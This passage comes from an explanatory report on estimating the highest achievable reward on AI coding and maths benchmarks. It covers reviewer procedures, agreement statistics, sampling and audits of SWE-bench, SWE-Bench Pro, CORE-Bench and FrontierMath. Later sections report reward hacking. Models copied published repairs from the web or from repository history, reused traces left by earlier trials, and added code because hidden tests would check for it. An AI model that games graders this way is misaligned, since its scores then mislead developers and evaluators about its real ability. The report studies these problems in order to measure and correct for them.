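Reviewers need a written classification of faults so that two people who notice the same problem record it the same way. For a ceiling estimate, it must at least separate faults that make the grader reject correct work from faults that make it accept wrong work, since only the first kind lowers the ceiling. In 2024, OpenAI's reviewers gave each SWE-bench item two scores from 0 to 3, one for how underspecified the instructions were and one for how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. Scores of 2 and 3 counted as severe. One item from the machine-learning library scikit-learn involves a function that ignores its "copy" option. The test passes only if the repaired function issues a deprecation warning with the exact wording that the maintainers chose in a discussion the solver can't see.

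A verdict of "broken" or "sound" is too coarse for calculating cᵢ, the expected reward of correct work on an item. It helps to also ask reviewers how many out of ten competent people who followed the instructions would pass. The answer is a guess, but it is better than setting cᵢ to zero for every faulty item.

Reviewers are also more likely to notice tests that go beyond the instructions if they read the instructions first. In the SWE-bench Verified item from the code checker pylint, the tests import a function called get_annotation. That import will surprise a reviewer who has read only the instructions, but it will look natural to one who has already seen the function in the reference solution. The tests for the SymPy item cover more issues than its instructions describe, and a reviewer who writes down what the instructions ask for before opening the tests will notice the difference.

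Reviewers should read model transcripts last, because a long record of failures can make a sound item look broken. In the 2026 review of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI had engineers judge each item from the instructions, tests and reference solution before using the model transcripts or the automated analysis. A stricter review would have had them read the instructions before seeing the tests and reference solution.

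Reviewers should also have to give evidence. Dan and colleagues' engineers recorded whether each claimed fault held fully, partly or not at all, and cited the file and line. Their single criterion was that if a hidden test checks a behaviour that the reference solution adds, the instructions must state that behaviour, but not how the reference implements it.

Some of the items under review should be ones believed to be sound. Otherwise, a high count of confirmed faults could come from reviewers who call nearly everything faulty. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, included such items when they checked an audit of SWE-Gym, a training set of software repairs. Language models had marked individual checks in the tests as unfair, and a mark counted only if the tests rejected a working alternative repair. Two of the researchers then judged a random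 selection of marked and unmarked checks without knowing the models' verdicts. They agreed that 33 of the 45 marked checks tested something that neither the instructions nor the code settled. Of the 30 unmarked checks, one researcher said this of three and the other of one.

Raw agreement between reviewers can mislead when most items are sound. Two reviewers who each call 90% of items sound at random will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

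kappa = (observed agreement − agreement by chance) / (1 − agreement by chance)

If those two reviewers agreed on 90% of items, kappa would be only (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.44. Zhang and colleagues' two reviewers reached a kappa of 0.89 when judging the fairness of test checks.

### Settling disagreements

Several people should review each item, and the rule for combining their verdicts can change the result more than the choice of people. Suppose that 20% of a set is broken, and that each reviewer independently catches 70% of broken items and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. With three reviewers per item, the rules compare as follows:

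| An item counts as broken if | Broken items caught | Sound items flagged | Share of the set called broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reviewer flags it | 97% | 27% | 41% |
| At least two flag it | 78% | 3% | 18% |
| All three flag it | 34% | 0.1% | 7% |

The first rule is useful for filtering because it leaves few broken items in the set, but it gives a poor estimate because it doubles their apparent share. OpenAI used this rule in 2024, taking the highest of three severity scores, and acknowledged that it probably removed sound items too. The majority rule comes closest to the true share of 20% here, although it would be less accurate with less careful reviewers.

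Discussion can settle many of the remaining disputes. OpenAI escalated disagreements and low-confidence cases in its 2026 review of SWE-Bench Pro, and Dan and colleagues gave high-priority claims a second independent review and then a third pass. The developer should keep the original votes, because they are the only record of how often a single reviewer makes mistakes.

### What a random sample can tell

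If reviewers check a random sample, the share of broken items they find estimates the share in the whole set. Suppose they find 12 broken items in a random 100. The best estimate is 12%, and the 95% interval contains every true share p for which a result of 12% would not be surprising:

|0.12 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / 100)

Solving for p gives an interval from 7.0% to 19.8%. This is the Wilson interval, which is more reliable than the simple plus-or-minus formula when the share is small. Quadrupling the sample roughly halves the width, so 48 broken items in 400 would give 9% to 16%. If the whole set has only 500 items, a sample of 100 covers a fifth of it, which makes the interval about a tenth narrower.

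That interval covers only the luck of the draw. It assumes that the reviewers are right, and their mistakes can matter more. With the error rates above, a single reviewer would flag about 10 of 100 items in a set with no faults at all. The correction has the same form as the one for grader errors:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (share of broken items caught − false-alarm rate)

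If a single reviewer flags 12% of items, the correction gives (0.12 − 0.10) / (0.70 − 0.10), or about 3%. If the majority of three reviewers flags the same share, the corrected estimate is still about 12%, so the correction hardly matters.

### Why failures make a biased sample

Reviewing only the items that models fail is an efficient way to find faults, because broken items are more common among them. For the same reason, the fault rate in those items can't be applied to the whole set. Wang, Xu and He (2026), in *PAIChecker*, classified all 500 SWE-bench Verified items by hand, looking for mismatches between the instructions and the code change that each item came from. They found mismatches in 14 of the 34 items (41%) that none of 131 AI agents had solved, compared with 5.7% of items that more than 100 agents had solved and 13.6% of the whole set. Extrapolating from the unsolved items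 would have overstated the overall share threefold.

Stratified sampling keeps most of the savings without the bias. The developer divides the set into solved and unsolved items, draws a random sample from each group, and weights the results by the size of the groups:

broken share = W_u × b_u + W_s × b_s

W_u and W_s are the shares of the set that are unsolved and solved, and b_u and b_s are the broken shares found in the two samples. If reviewers also estimate cᵢ, replacing b_u and b_s with the average cᵢ in each sample gives the ceiling directly. With n_u and n_s items reviewed, the standard error is

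√(W_u² × b_u(1 − b_u) / n_u + W_s² × b_s(1 − b_s) / n_s)

In a hypothetical set, 20% of the items are unsolved. Reviewers check 60 unsolved and 60 solved items and find that 30 of the unsolved items and 3 of the solved items are broken. The estimated fraction of broken items in the whole set is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.14, with a standard error of 0.026. A simple random sample of 120 items would give a standard error of 0.032.

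In this example, about 76 of the 120 reviews should go to solved items for the most precise estimate, even though most of the faults are in unsolved items. The solved group is four times as large, so it contributes three quarters of the estimate's variance. Three broken items in a sample of 60 solved ones are compatible with a true share anywhere from 2% to 14%.

Zhang and colleagues' audit supplies real figures for both groups. It covered a pool of 1,413 SWE-Gym tasks, of which a small model had solved 54% in none of eight attempts and the rest in one to seven. (The pool left out tasks that the model always solved.) The audit found tests that reject correct repairs, and that the researchers did not manage to remedy by adding to the instructions, in 71.3% of the first group and 18.2% of the second. The share for the pool is

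0.54 × 0.713 + 0.46 × 0.182 = 0.47

The human check suggests a small correction. The two reviewers confirmed all 8 of the marked checks from never-solved tasks, but only 25 of the 37 from tasks the model sometimes solved. Scaling the second share down accordingly gives 0.44. Eight cases are too few to be sure that the first share needs no correction.

These figures count tasks whose tests reject at least some correct repairs, so the pool's ceiling is higher than 0.56. The model occasionally solved the faulty tasks in the second group. When Zhang and colleagues disabled the unfair checks on 20 of these tasks and regraded the failed training attempts, 30% passed, so the tests had been rejecting some acceptable work.

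Zhang and colleagues also had a good way to test a reviewer's diagnosis. If an item is unfair because its instructions omit a requirement, adding that requirement should raise the success rate. On 154 tasks with such an addition, the model succeeded an average of 2.1 more times in eight attempts. On one task, adding a single sentence raised the number of successes from zero to seven. Repeat measurements of 92 unchanged tasks showed no change.

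### Reviewing rejected attempts

Reviewers can also read attempts that the grader rejected and look for correct ones. *Research Update*, from the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes a small study of this kind in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model, attempted 18 real tasks from two open-source projects. Reviewers read 15 of the submissions. All 11 that had failed the tests had missing or incorrect core functionality, so the reviewers found no false negatives. With only 11 cases, up to about 24% of rejected attempts could still have been correct.

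The other four submissions passed the tests, but the reviewers judged none ready to merge. Most lacked documentation or adequate tests of their own, and one had a fault in its core functionality. A reviewer who marks attempts by what a maintainer would accept will see errors in almost every grader. For the reward ceiling, though, an attempt is correct if it does the task as the instructions describe it, so missing documentation counts against it only if the instructions ask for documentation.

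### Two reviews of SWE-bench

The largest public review of this kind was OpenAI's in 2024. OpenAI drew 1,699 items at random from the SWE-bench test set and recruited 93 software developers experienced in Python. Its engineers first carefully labelled 50 items, and each developer had to pass a test based on these. Three developers then reviewed each item. At least one of them found severely underspecified instructions in 38.3% of the items and tests that might unfairly reject valid solutions in 61.1%. OpenAI discarded every item with a severe score or another major problem, which removed 68.3% of the sample.

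About 540 items were left, and 500 of them became SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI kept as many as it could of the items estimated to take more than an hour to fix, and chose the rest at random. The 68.3% removal rate applies to the original test set because the 1,699 items were a random sample of it. It probably overstates the share of broken items, because one developer's objection was enough to remove an item.

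Even this strict filter missed many faults. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 items. It chose those items because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each item, and another team checked every fault they reported.

| Finding | Share of the 138 | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand particular implementation details, as in the pylint item | 35.5% | 49 |
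| Tests cover functions that the instructions omit, as in the SymPy item | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

In 2024, no reviewer gave any of these 82 items a severe score. Those reviewers had the same tests, but an overly specific test is easy to miss until a correct solution fails it. By 2026, OpenAI could learn from a capable model's many failed attempts.

The 59.4% fault rate applies to the 138 items that were hardest for o3, though people often quote it as if it described the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty items are 16.4% of the 500, and the audit did not cover the 362 items outside that group. Because o3 solved those 362 consistently, their tests must accept at least the solutions it wrote. Few of these tests are likely to reject all correct work, unless o3 had memorised details that the instructions leave out.

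Wang, Xu and He's classification covers those 362 items but is only a rough guide to their faults. If they were faulty at the 5.7% rate of the widely solved items, they would add about 21, for a total of 103, or 21% of the set. However, Wang, Xu and He compared the instructions mainly with the discussion around the original code change. They recorded only one item whose tests demand exact wording that the instructions omit, whereas OpenAI's engineers found 49 with tests that were too specific. Their most common category was a reference solution that was incomplete or introduced new bugs, which does not necessarily stop a correct repair from passing. Reviewing a random sample of the 362 by OpenAI's method would give a much better estimate of how many are faulty.

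If correct work never passed on the 82 faulty items and always passed on the other 418, the ceiling of SWE-bench Verified would be 0.836. The true ceiling could be higher, because OpenAI describes the faulty items as "extremely difficult or impossible", and some correct work does pass on some of them. It could be lower if the unaudited items contain faults.

Automated audits can extend a review like this if people check a sample of the results. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent flagged both the pylint and the SymPy items as seriously faulty without having read OpenAI's findings. People checked 25 of its serious flags on SWE-bench Verified and fully confirmed 92% of them, though this doesn't measure how many faults the agent missed. On Terminal-Bench 2, the agent found 14 of the 21 task faults that the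 benchmark's maintainers had independently fixed. The flags are best used to define groups for stratified sampling, with people reviewing some unflagged items too.

### Conflicting counts for SWE-Bench Pro

In July 2026, OpenAI applied a similar process to the 731 public items of SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter read the instructions, tests and model attempts, and flagged 286 items as possibly broken. Two separate reviews then covered the flagged items. In one, AI agents ran the tests, searched the code for conventions that might resolve an ambiguity, and reported to a researcher. The researcher made the final decision and found 200 items broken. In the other, five engineers reviewed each item and found 249 broken.

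Other groups have counted faults in the same 731 items and arrived at very different totals:

| Reviewers | What they counted | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's automated filter | Possibly broken | 286 | 39% |
| OpenAI's agents and a researcher | Broken | 200 | 27% |
| OpenAI's engineers | Broken | 249 | 34% |
| Dan and colleagues | Repaired or removed | 480 | 66% |
| Dan and colleagues | Unstated requirement, or instructions that contradict the tests | 156 | 21% |
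| The model panel in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* | Tests that go significantly beyond the instructions | 115 | 16% |

Much of the spread comes from what each count included. The engineers gave weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 items), compared with 4.1% (about 30 items) for the agent route. Weak tests don't lower the ceiling, and excluding them reduces the engineers' count to about 180 and the agents' to about 170, which shrinks the gap from 49 items to about 10. This subtraction is approximate because the engineers often gave an item several labels, and some items with weak tests may also have an overly strict one.

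The two routes also agreed fairly well on the kind of fault. Where the agent route had assigned a category, the engineers' judgments overlapped with it in 74% of cases. "Not broken" was not the engineers' most common label for any of the 286 flagged items, although they counted only 249 as broken. The other 37 presumably had faults that weren't severe enough or too little agreement between reviewers.

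Dan and colleagues' total of 480 is high because it counts repairs, many of them minor. In 223 of these items, the only specific change was to the files that control grading, for example to run the tests for one part of a repository instead of all of it. Such changes can prevent crashes and timeouts, but most correct work would have earned reward on many of these items without them. Counting only unstated requirements and contradictions gives a total of 156, which is close to OpenAI's figures when weak tests are excluded.

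Dan and colleagues' last round of audits also flagged 200 items, but the matching count is a coincidence. That round examined the set after engineers had revised many of the 387 items that an earlier automated audit had flagged. On closer review, the engineers kept 43 of the 200 items unchanged, repaired 68 and discarded 89.

OpenAI's reviewers checked only the 286 flagged items, so nobody knows how many faults its filter missed among the other 445. Dan and colleagues' experience suggests that filters miss many faults. They repaired unstated requirements in 119 items, but only 25 of these repairs came from confirmed flags, and the other 94 came from a final pass over the whole set. OpenAI could have checked a random sample of the 445 with little extra effort. If reviewers had checked 100 of them and found no faults, the 95% upper bound on the fault rate would have been 3%, or about 13 further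 broken items.

Dan and colleagues checked their repairs by both judging items and attempting to solve them. After one engineer edited an item's instructions, a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, wrote a solution from the new text. They kept the edit only if that solution passed the hidden tests. A passing solution is stronger evidence that the repair worked than a second opinion, though a single success does not show that the tests accept every correct approach.

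### Why an average human score is not a ceiling

Developers often have people attempt a whole benchmark and publish their average score, which readers may mistake for the highest possible score. The average measures how reliable those people were, and it can be far below the ceiling. Suppose four people try the same four puzzles and each fails a different one. Their average is 0.75, but each puzzle was solved by three people, so the ceiling is 1.0.

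ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) tested candidate puzzles on 407 members of the public, who made 13,405 attempts at individual test grids and succeeded in 62% of them. Many of these puzzles were left out of the final set, for which the success rate was 66% across all attempts at test grids and 75% when averaged by puzzle. Between two and ten people tried each puzzle, and at least two solved it.

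People solved every puzzle in the final set, so if the grader accepts every correct answer, the ceiling is 1 rather than any of the three percentages. A model that levels off at 0.66 has matched the average attempt and may still have a third of the reward to gain. People failed for reasons unrelated to the puzzles. They worked in 90-minute sessions and earned $5 for each correct task, so it made sense to move on quickly from a hard puzzle. They spent a median of 2.3 minutes on each attempted grid.

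At least two people solved each puzzle, partly because Chollet and colleagues dropped candidates that fewer than two people could solve at least in part. This selection doesn't weaken the successes as evidence about the remaining puzzles, but two successes don't prove that a puzzle has only one defensible answer. If several people independently give the same wrong answer, a reviewer should check whether the examples also fit the rule they used.

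Counting an item as solvable if anyone solves it gives a better estimate of the ceiling than averaging people's success rates. *H-ARC* (2024) reports results for the 800 public puzzles of the original ARC set, with about ten people per puzzle and three attempts each. 98.8% of the puzzles were solved by at least one person, which leaves about ten unsolved, and more than 90% were solved by at least three. Like pass@k, this pooled figure approaches the share of solvable items from below, so more test-takers might have solved some of the remaining puzzles.

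The average understates the ceiling even more on long tasks, where one slip can lose the whole reward. If a person makes an uncorrected mistake in 1% of minutes, they will finish a two-minute task correctly 98% of the time and a 96-minute task only 38% of the time. These are roughly the median times people took to complete tasks in the first and second versions of OSWorld, a set of computer-use tasks, according to *OSWorld 2.0* (2026). For the second version, two annotators completed each task from start to finish and checked that its instructions were solvable and that its scoring matched the intended outcome. The developers revised tasks on which the annotators disagreed and removed those that remained infeasible or ambiguous. A developer can use such completions to identify which tasks can be solved, whereas the same people's average score would mostly reflect how often they slipped.

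## Cases in which an assumed ceiling was wrong

Most public cases of a mistaken reward ceiling come from benchmarks, because laboratories seldom publish item-level results from their training sets. The same arithmetic applies to both, since a benchmark score is also an average reward over items. The main difference is that training changes the model. A policy that sometimes passes an item without doing the work will do so more often once training rewards it, so the shortcuts described below could have larger effects in a training run.

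### CORE-Bench: a poor setup and a strict grader

CORE-Bench tests whether an AI agent can reproduce results from published papers in computer science, social science and medicine. In the hardest version, the agent gets a paper's code repository, installs the required software, runs the code, and answers questions about the output. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, first scored 42%. The benchmark's developers had run every task by hand three times and meant to exclude impossible ones, so they had reason to assume a ceiling of 100% and to attribute the remaining 58% to the agent's lack of ability.

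The score later rose to 95%. In its guide to evaluating agents, Anthropic attributes the rise to grading fixes and a less constrained scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. It describes the grading faults at length but mentions the scaffold only in passing, so a reader could easily conclude that the grading fixes accounted for most of the gain.

The benchmark's developers separate the two causes in the HAL team's *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (2025). HAL, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, had tested many models with one standard scaffold called CORE-Agent. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, ran Opus 4.5 with Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold, and reported several grading errors. The scores on the official leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, correspond to these numbers of tasks:

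| Scaffold and grading | Score | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent, original grading | 42.2% | 19 of 45 |
| Claude Code, original grading | 77.8% | 35 of 45 |
| Claude Code, corrected grading | 95.5% | 42 of 44 |

Changing the scaffold added 36 points and correcting the grading added 18, so about two thirds of the gain came from the scaffold. This split depends on the order of the changes. With CORE-Agent, Opus 4.5 probably produced fewer correct answers for the grader to reject, so correcting the grading first would have added less. The published figures also disagree by one task, because the HAL team reports regrading eight answers as correct and removing one task, which would give 43 passes.

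A restrictive scaffold lowers the ceiling only if it makes correct work impossible. The older Claude Opus 4.1 scored 51% with CORE-Agent, so that scaffold did not cap scores at 42%. Switching to Claude Code lowered Opus 4.1's score to 42% but raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 44% to 62%. The HAL team don't know why, but they suggest that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones. The 42% score with CORE-Agent was a limit of one model in that scaffold, much as a rounding error held one of Khatri and colleagues' plateaus at 0.52.

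The grading faults did lower the ceiling. To allow for small variations, the developers had accepted any number within a 95% prediction interval around their own three results. The usual formula for three runs with mean m and standard deviation s is

m ± 4.30 × s × √(1 + 1/3)

which allows about five standard deviations either way. But if all three runs give exactly the same number, s is zero and the interval has no width. The grader then rejects an answer that differs in the last decimal place. Anthropic gives the example of an answer of 96.12 that failed because the grader expected 96.124991…. On other tasks the instructions were ambiguous, and the grader rejected valid interpretations.

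The task that the HAL team removed worked when they built the benchmark, but its code downloads a dataset from a web address that no longer exists. A ceiling can therefore fall after someone has carefully checked it, even if nobody edits the task set.

If correct work always failed the nine faulty tasks, the original ceiling was 36/45, or 0.80. It was probably a little higher, because a solver that reported every decimal place or happened to choose the expected interpretation would have passed some of them. Opus 4.5 scored 78% with Claude Code, already close to the ceiling, and only two of its ten failures were due to its own errors. But with CORE-Agent it scored 38 points below the ceiling, and repairing the tasks would have closed little of that gap.

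Nobody had noticed the faults while the best agents scored about 20%. An agent that can solve a fifth of the tasks will give a correct answer on only one or two of eight faulty ones, and correct answers marked wrong are hard to spot among 36 failures. The HAL team conclude that people should check the last unsolved tasks on a benchmark by hand.

### FrontierMath before and after its revision

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of original mathematics problems, which typically take a specialist several hours and sometimes days. A model submits a short program that returns its answer, and the grader compares the result with an answer key. Tiers 1–3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research level. The difficulty of the problems seems enough to explain low scores.

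In May 2026, Epoch AI reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people had checked the flags, Epoch released a second version in June. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the revision corrected 123 problems and removed five in Tiers 1–3, and corrected 12 and removed seven in Tier 4. In total, 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%, were corrected or removed.

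If correct answers to these problems never earned the reward, the original ceiling was 172/300 = 0.57 for Tiers 1–3 and 31/50 = 0.62 for Tier 4. Those figures are probably slightly low, since a solver could sometimes guess the intended version of a faulty problem. Based on the earlier count of fatal errors, the ceiling for the whole set would be about 0.67.

Scores from before and after the revision allow a check. If a model is equally good at the faulty problems (once repaired) and the sound ones, its new score should be its old score divided by the old ceiling. GPT-5.4 Pro's old scores come from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, and its new ones from Doroshenko (2026) in *AI Benchmark Digest*, a newsletter that compiles benchmark results. GPT-5.2's old score comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*, and its new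 one from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* page. GPT-5 Pro's scores come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5 Pro* pages.

| Model and tier | Original score | Original score ÷ original ceiling | Score after the revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 50% | 87% | 82% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 38% | 60% | 59% |
| GPT-5.2, Tier 4 | 17% | 27% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4 | 13% | 20% | 20% |

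The match is good, given that Tier 4 now has only 41 private problems, so each is worth 2.4 points. It supports the view that most of the errors caused correct answers to be marked wrong. On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro seemed to be halfway to a perfect score but was probably within 10 to 20 points of the ceiling. The comparison is imperfect because the runs may have used different settings. GPT-5.2's old score is for its highest reasoning setting, and Epoch's page doesn't specify the setting for the new one.

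Correcting bad problems accounts for more of the rise than removing them. Even if GPT-5.4 Pro had failed all seven of the Tier 4 problems that Epoch removed, dropping them would have raised its score only from 18/48 to 18/41, or 44%. The other 15 percentage points come from solving six more problems.

Epoch had found two of the Tier 4 faults earlier. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* page, one was in the grader, so Epoch regraded saved answers in January 2026 and found that GPT-5 Pro and several versions of GPT-5.2 had solved the problem. The other was in the problem statement, which made the saved answers useless, so Epoch reran every model that had scored above 10%, and only two solved the corrected problem.

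Pooling successes across models would not have revealed the true ceiling. By the time Epoch had tested GPT-5.4 Pro, all models in all recorded runs had solved only 20 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, or about 42%. Ten more runs of GPT-5.4 at a high setting together solved 38% of the tier, no more than GPT-5.4 Pro solved in a single run. A developer might have inferred a ceiling near 0.42 from these results. But the faults alone would have capped the score at about 0.62, and many of the remaining problems were too hard for the models of the time. Epoch's listing now shows a best score of 100% on the revised tier. If that score reflects correct work, the ceiling there is 1.

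Memorisation probably doesn't explain GPT-5.4 Pro's scores. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to many of the problems and solutions, while Epoch holds out the rest. On the original Tiers 1–3, the model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. On Tier 4, it solved 25% and 55% respectively. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant, and memorisation would produce the opposite of the larger one.

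According to Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the revision of FrontierMath raised scores across the board but left the ranking of models similar. A benchmark with many broken items can therefore still rank models well. But a developer training a model needs to know how much reward is left to gain, and the original FrontierMath was badly misleading about that.

### SWE-Bench Pro: scores above the supposed limit

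A ceiling estimate can also be too low. In July 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the 731 public items in SWE-Bench Pro were broken, which suggests a ceiling of about 70%. But OpenAI noted in the same audit that the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Leodex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5* attributes the 80.3% to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

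Part of the contradiction comes from counting the wrong faults. OpenAI's total includes items with weak tests, which don't lower the ceiling. Removing them gives a higher estimate for each of OpenAI's two review paths:

| Review path | Broken | Weak tests as the main fault | Ceiling if all broken items count | Ceiling without weak tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents and a researcher | 27.4% | 4.1% | 72.6% | 76.7% |
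| Five engineers per item | 34.1% | 9.4% | 65.9% | 75.3% |

Both corrected ceilings remain below 80.3%, so weak tests explain only part of the excess.

A score of 80.3% means that Fable 5 passed 587 items. Even if it passed every item that accepts correct work, it must also have passed 26 to 36 of the items that supposedly don't. This excess over the ceiling is a minimum. The true number of passes on faulty items is probably much higher, because no model is likely to pass every sound item. If Fable 5 passed 90% of the sound items, it would need 82 to 91 passes on the faulty ones, or about half of them.

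Any overly strict tests among the 445 items that OpenAI's reviewers did not examine would lower the ceiling further and make the puzzle harder to explain.

### Memorised repairs

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found 82 faulty items, which implies a ceiling of 83.6%. Scores have come close to that ceiling. The best score was 80.9% when OpenAI published the audit in February 2026, and the best in Epoch's listing is now 83%.

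That score is below the estimate, but suspiciously close to it. The top-scoring model passed 415 tasks, so if it passed none of the 82 faulty ones, it solved 415 of the other 418. It probably passed some of the faulty ones. If it passed 31 of them, the number of almost impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved, it solved 384 of the other 418, or 92%, and still had 34 sound tasks to learn.

GPT-5.2's reasoning on one task supports OpenAI's view that contamination explains those 31 successes. The task concerns Django, a Python web framework, and its tests require a new parameter called edit_only that the instructions do not explicitly request. The model recalled that Django had introduced a parameter of this name around version 4.1 or 4.2, later than the version used in the task. Its stated reason for adding the parameter was that hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

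It isn't clear whether this counts as cheating. Django's release notes are public, and an experienced Django programmer today might remember the parameter too. But a solver who had only the instructions and the old code would have no reason to choose that name. The pass therefore belongs in the maximum by any means, but in the ceiling only if the developer counts knowledge of later versions as ordinary expertise.

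OpenAI also tested directly whether models had memorised the tasks. For each SWE-bench Verified item, GPT-5 received the full task, including the reference fix and the tests, and had 15 turns to draw details out of the model being tested, which was GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash Preview. One judging model rated how much task-specific information each reply revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 had not given away the answer in the strongest cases. People then read those cases.

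All three models could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the instructions for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only its ID. This is strong evidence that the models had seen some tasks in training, but OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks were affected, so nobody can correct the scores for contamination. A model that remembers a repair may also be able to solve the task without remembering it.

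Memorisation is a weaker explanation for the scores on SWE-Bench Pro. The same procedure found fewer and milder cases there, and no model reproduced a complete reference repair word for word.

### Answers looked up during the attempt

A model can find a published repair while working, even if it doesn't remember it. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, June 2026) reports tests of this by Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools. An AI auditor read 731 attempts at SWE-Bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum effort setting, without knowing which had passed. It judged that in 57% of them the model had found the published repair on the web and copied it almost unchanged. In another 9%, the model had taken the repair from the repository's own history, which included changes made after the bug.

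Cursor then reran the benchmark with that history removed and internet access restricted to sites for downloading software packages.

| Model | Open environment | Closed environment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, maximum effort | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model | 74.7% | 54.0% |

Opus 4.8 scored 10 to 12 points above the corrected ceiling of 75–77% in the open environment and 2 to 4 points below it in the closed one. Lookups are therefore enough to explain the excess, though closing the environment may also have blocked some honest use of documentation.

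Lookups raised the score by much less than one would expect from their frequency. The auditor judged that 63% of Opus 4.8's successes, about 400 items, relied on a retrieved repair. But the model had only about 100 fewer successes overall in the closed environment, so it could apparently solve about three quarters of those 400 items without the lookup. Subtracting every retrieved success from the score would have left 32%, far below the model's score in the closed environment.

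Cursor sells a model that competes with Anthropic's, and the article promotes Cursor's private benchmark. However, the score of the company's own model fell the most, and the company had no commercial reason to invent that result. The auditor's findings are weaker evidence because the article doesn't report how often the auditor was wrong, but the before-and-after scores don't depend on those findings.

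The size of the effect varies with the model and the setup. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, lost less than 1 point in the closed environment on the same items and tests. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related set in several programming languages, Opus 4.8 lost 4 to 5 points at its three lower effort settings and 8 to 9 at the two highest. Cursor also saw more lookups when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping. A policy that learns to persist during training might likewise begin to find answers it had missed at the start, which would raise the reward curve without changing the ceiling.

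Access to old attempts can have the same result. Anthropic observed Claude gaining an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the repository history from previous trials. In reinforcement learning, a policy attempts each item many times, so if the environment carries over such traces, later attempts could find the answer there once one attempt has succeeded.

Jain's tests don't include Fable 5, so they can't show how it reached 80.3%. Results from different setups are also hard to compare. Leodex lists Opus 4.8 at 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, 18 points below Cursor's figure for the same model at maximum effort, and that gap is larger than the disagreement over the ceiling. However, there is independent evidence of copying on this benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analytics company Artificial Analysis dropped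 SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June after finding that some models had copied solutions from project histories.

Looking up a result counts as correct work if the task set's rules allow it. FrontierMath lets models search the literature, and GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently with the help of a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known of the preprint, but the solution followed the rules, so the problem counts as solvable. A developer has to settle such rules before estimating a ceiling, because they change what an ideal solver may do. If copying a published repair counted as correct work on SWE-Bench Pro, many items with unstated requirements would become solvable and the ceiling would be well above 77%.

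### Inferred requirements and strict reviewers

The estimate may also be too low, because reasonable people disagree about which unstated requirements a solver could infer. A coding agent can search a whole repository for naming conventions and similar functions. OpenAI's engineers called more items broken than its agents did, and they may have missed some of these clues.

A small amount of leniency would remove the contradiction. Write c for the average reward of correct work on the items classed as broken, leaving out those with weak tests. On the agents' count the ceiling is then

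0.767 + 0.233 × c

This reaches 0.803 at c = 0.15, and the engineers' count requires c = 0.20. Both values are modest, since an overly strict test still accepts correct repairs that happen to match it.

But this only raises the ceiling to Fable 5's score, and the model would still have to pass every sound item. If it passed 90% of the sound items, it would need to pass about 50% of the rest. Inference and lucky matches could explain some of those passes, but it is hard to attribute all of them to these causes when both review paths examined the same items in detail and found so many unfair.

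Opus 4.8's score of 73.0% in the closed environment also suggests that the estimate is somewhat low. If the score came entirely from sound items, the model passed 95–97% of them. A very strong model could do that, but it seems more likely that Opus 4.8 also passed some of the supposedly broken items through inference or memory, which restricting internet access does not remove.

Items whose instructions contradict their tests can help to distinguish these explanations. The Decoder describes one from the Open Library project in which the instructions ask for a single space but the hidden test expects two, so a solver who follows the instructions fails. A model that passes has ignored the instructions, guessed, followed a convention elsewhere in the code, or seen the answer. Developers can read the code to check for such a convention. If there is none, correct work cannot pass the item, and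 several unexplained passes on items of this kind would be strong evidence that the model had memorised or retrieved the answers.

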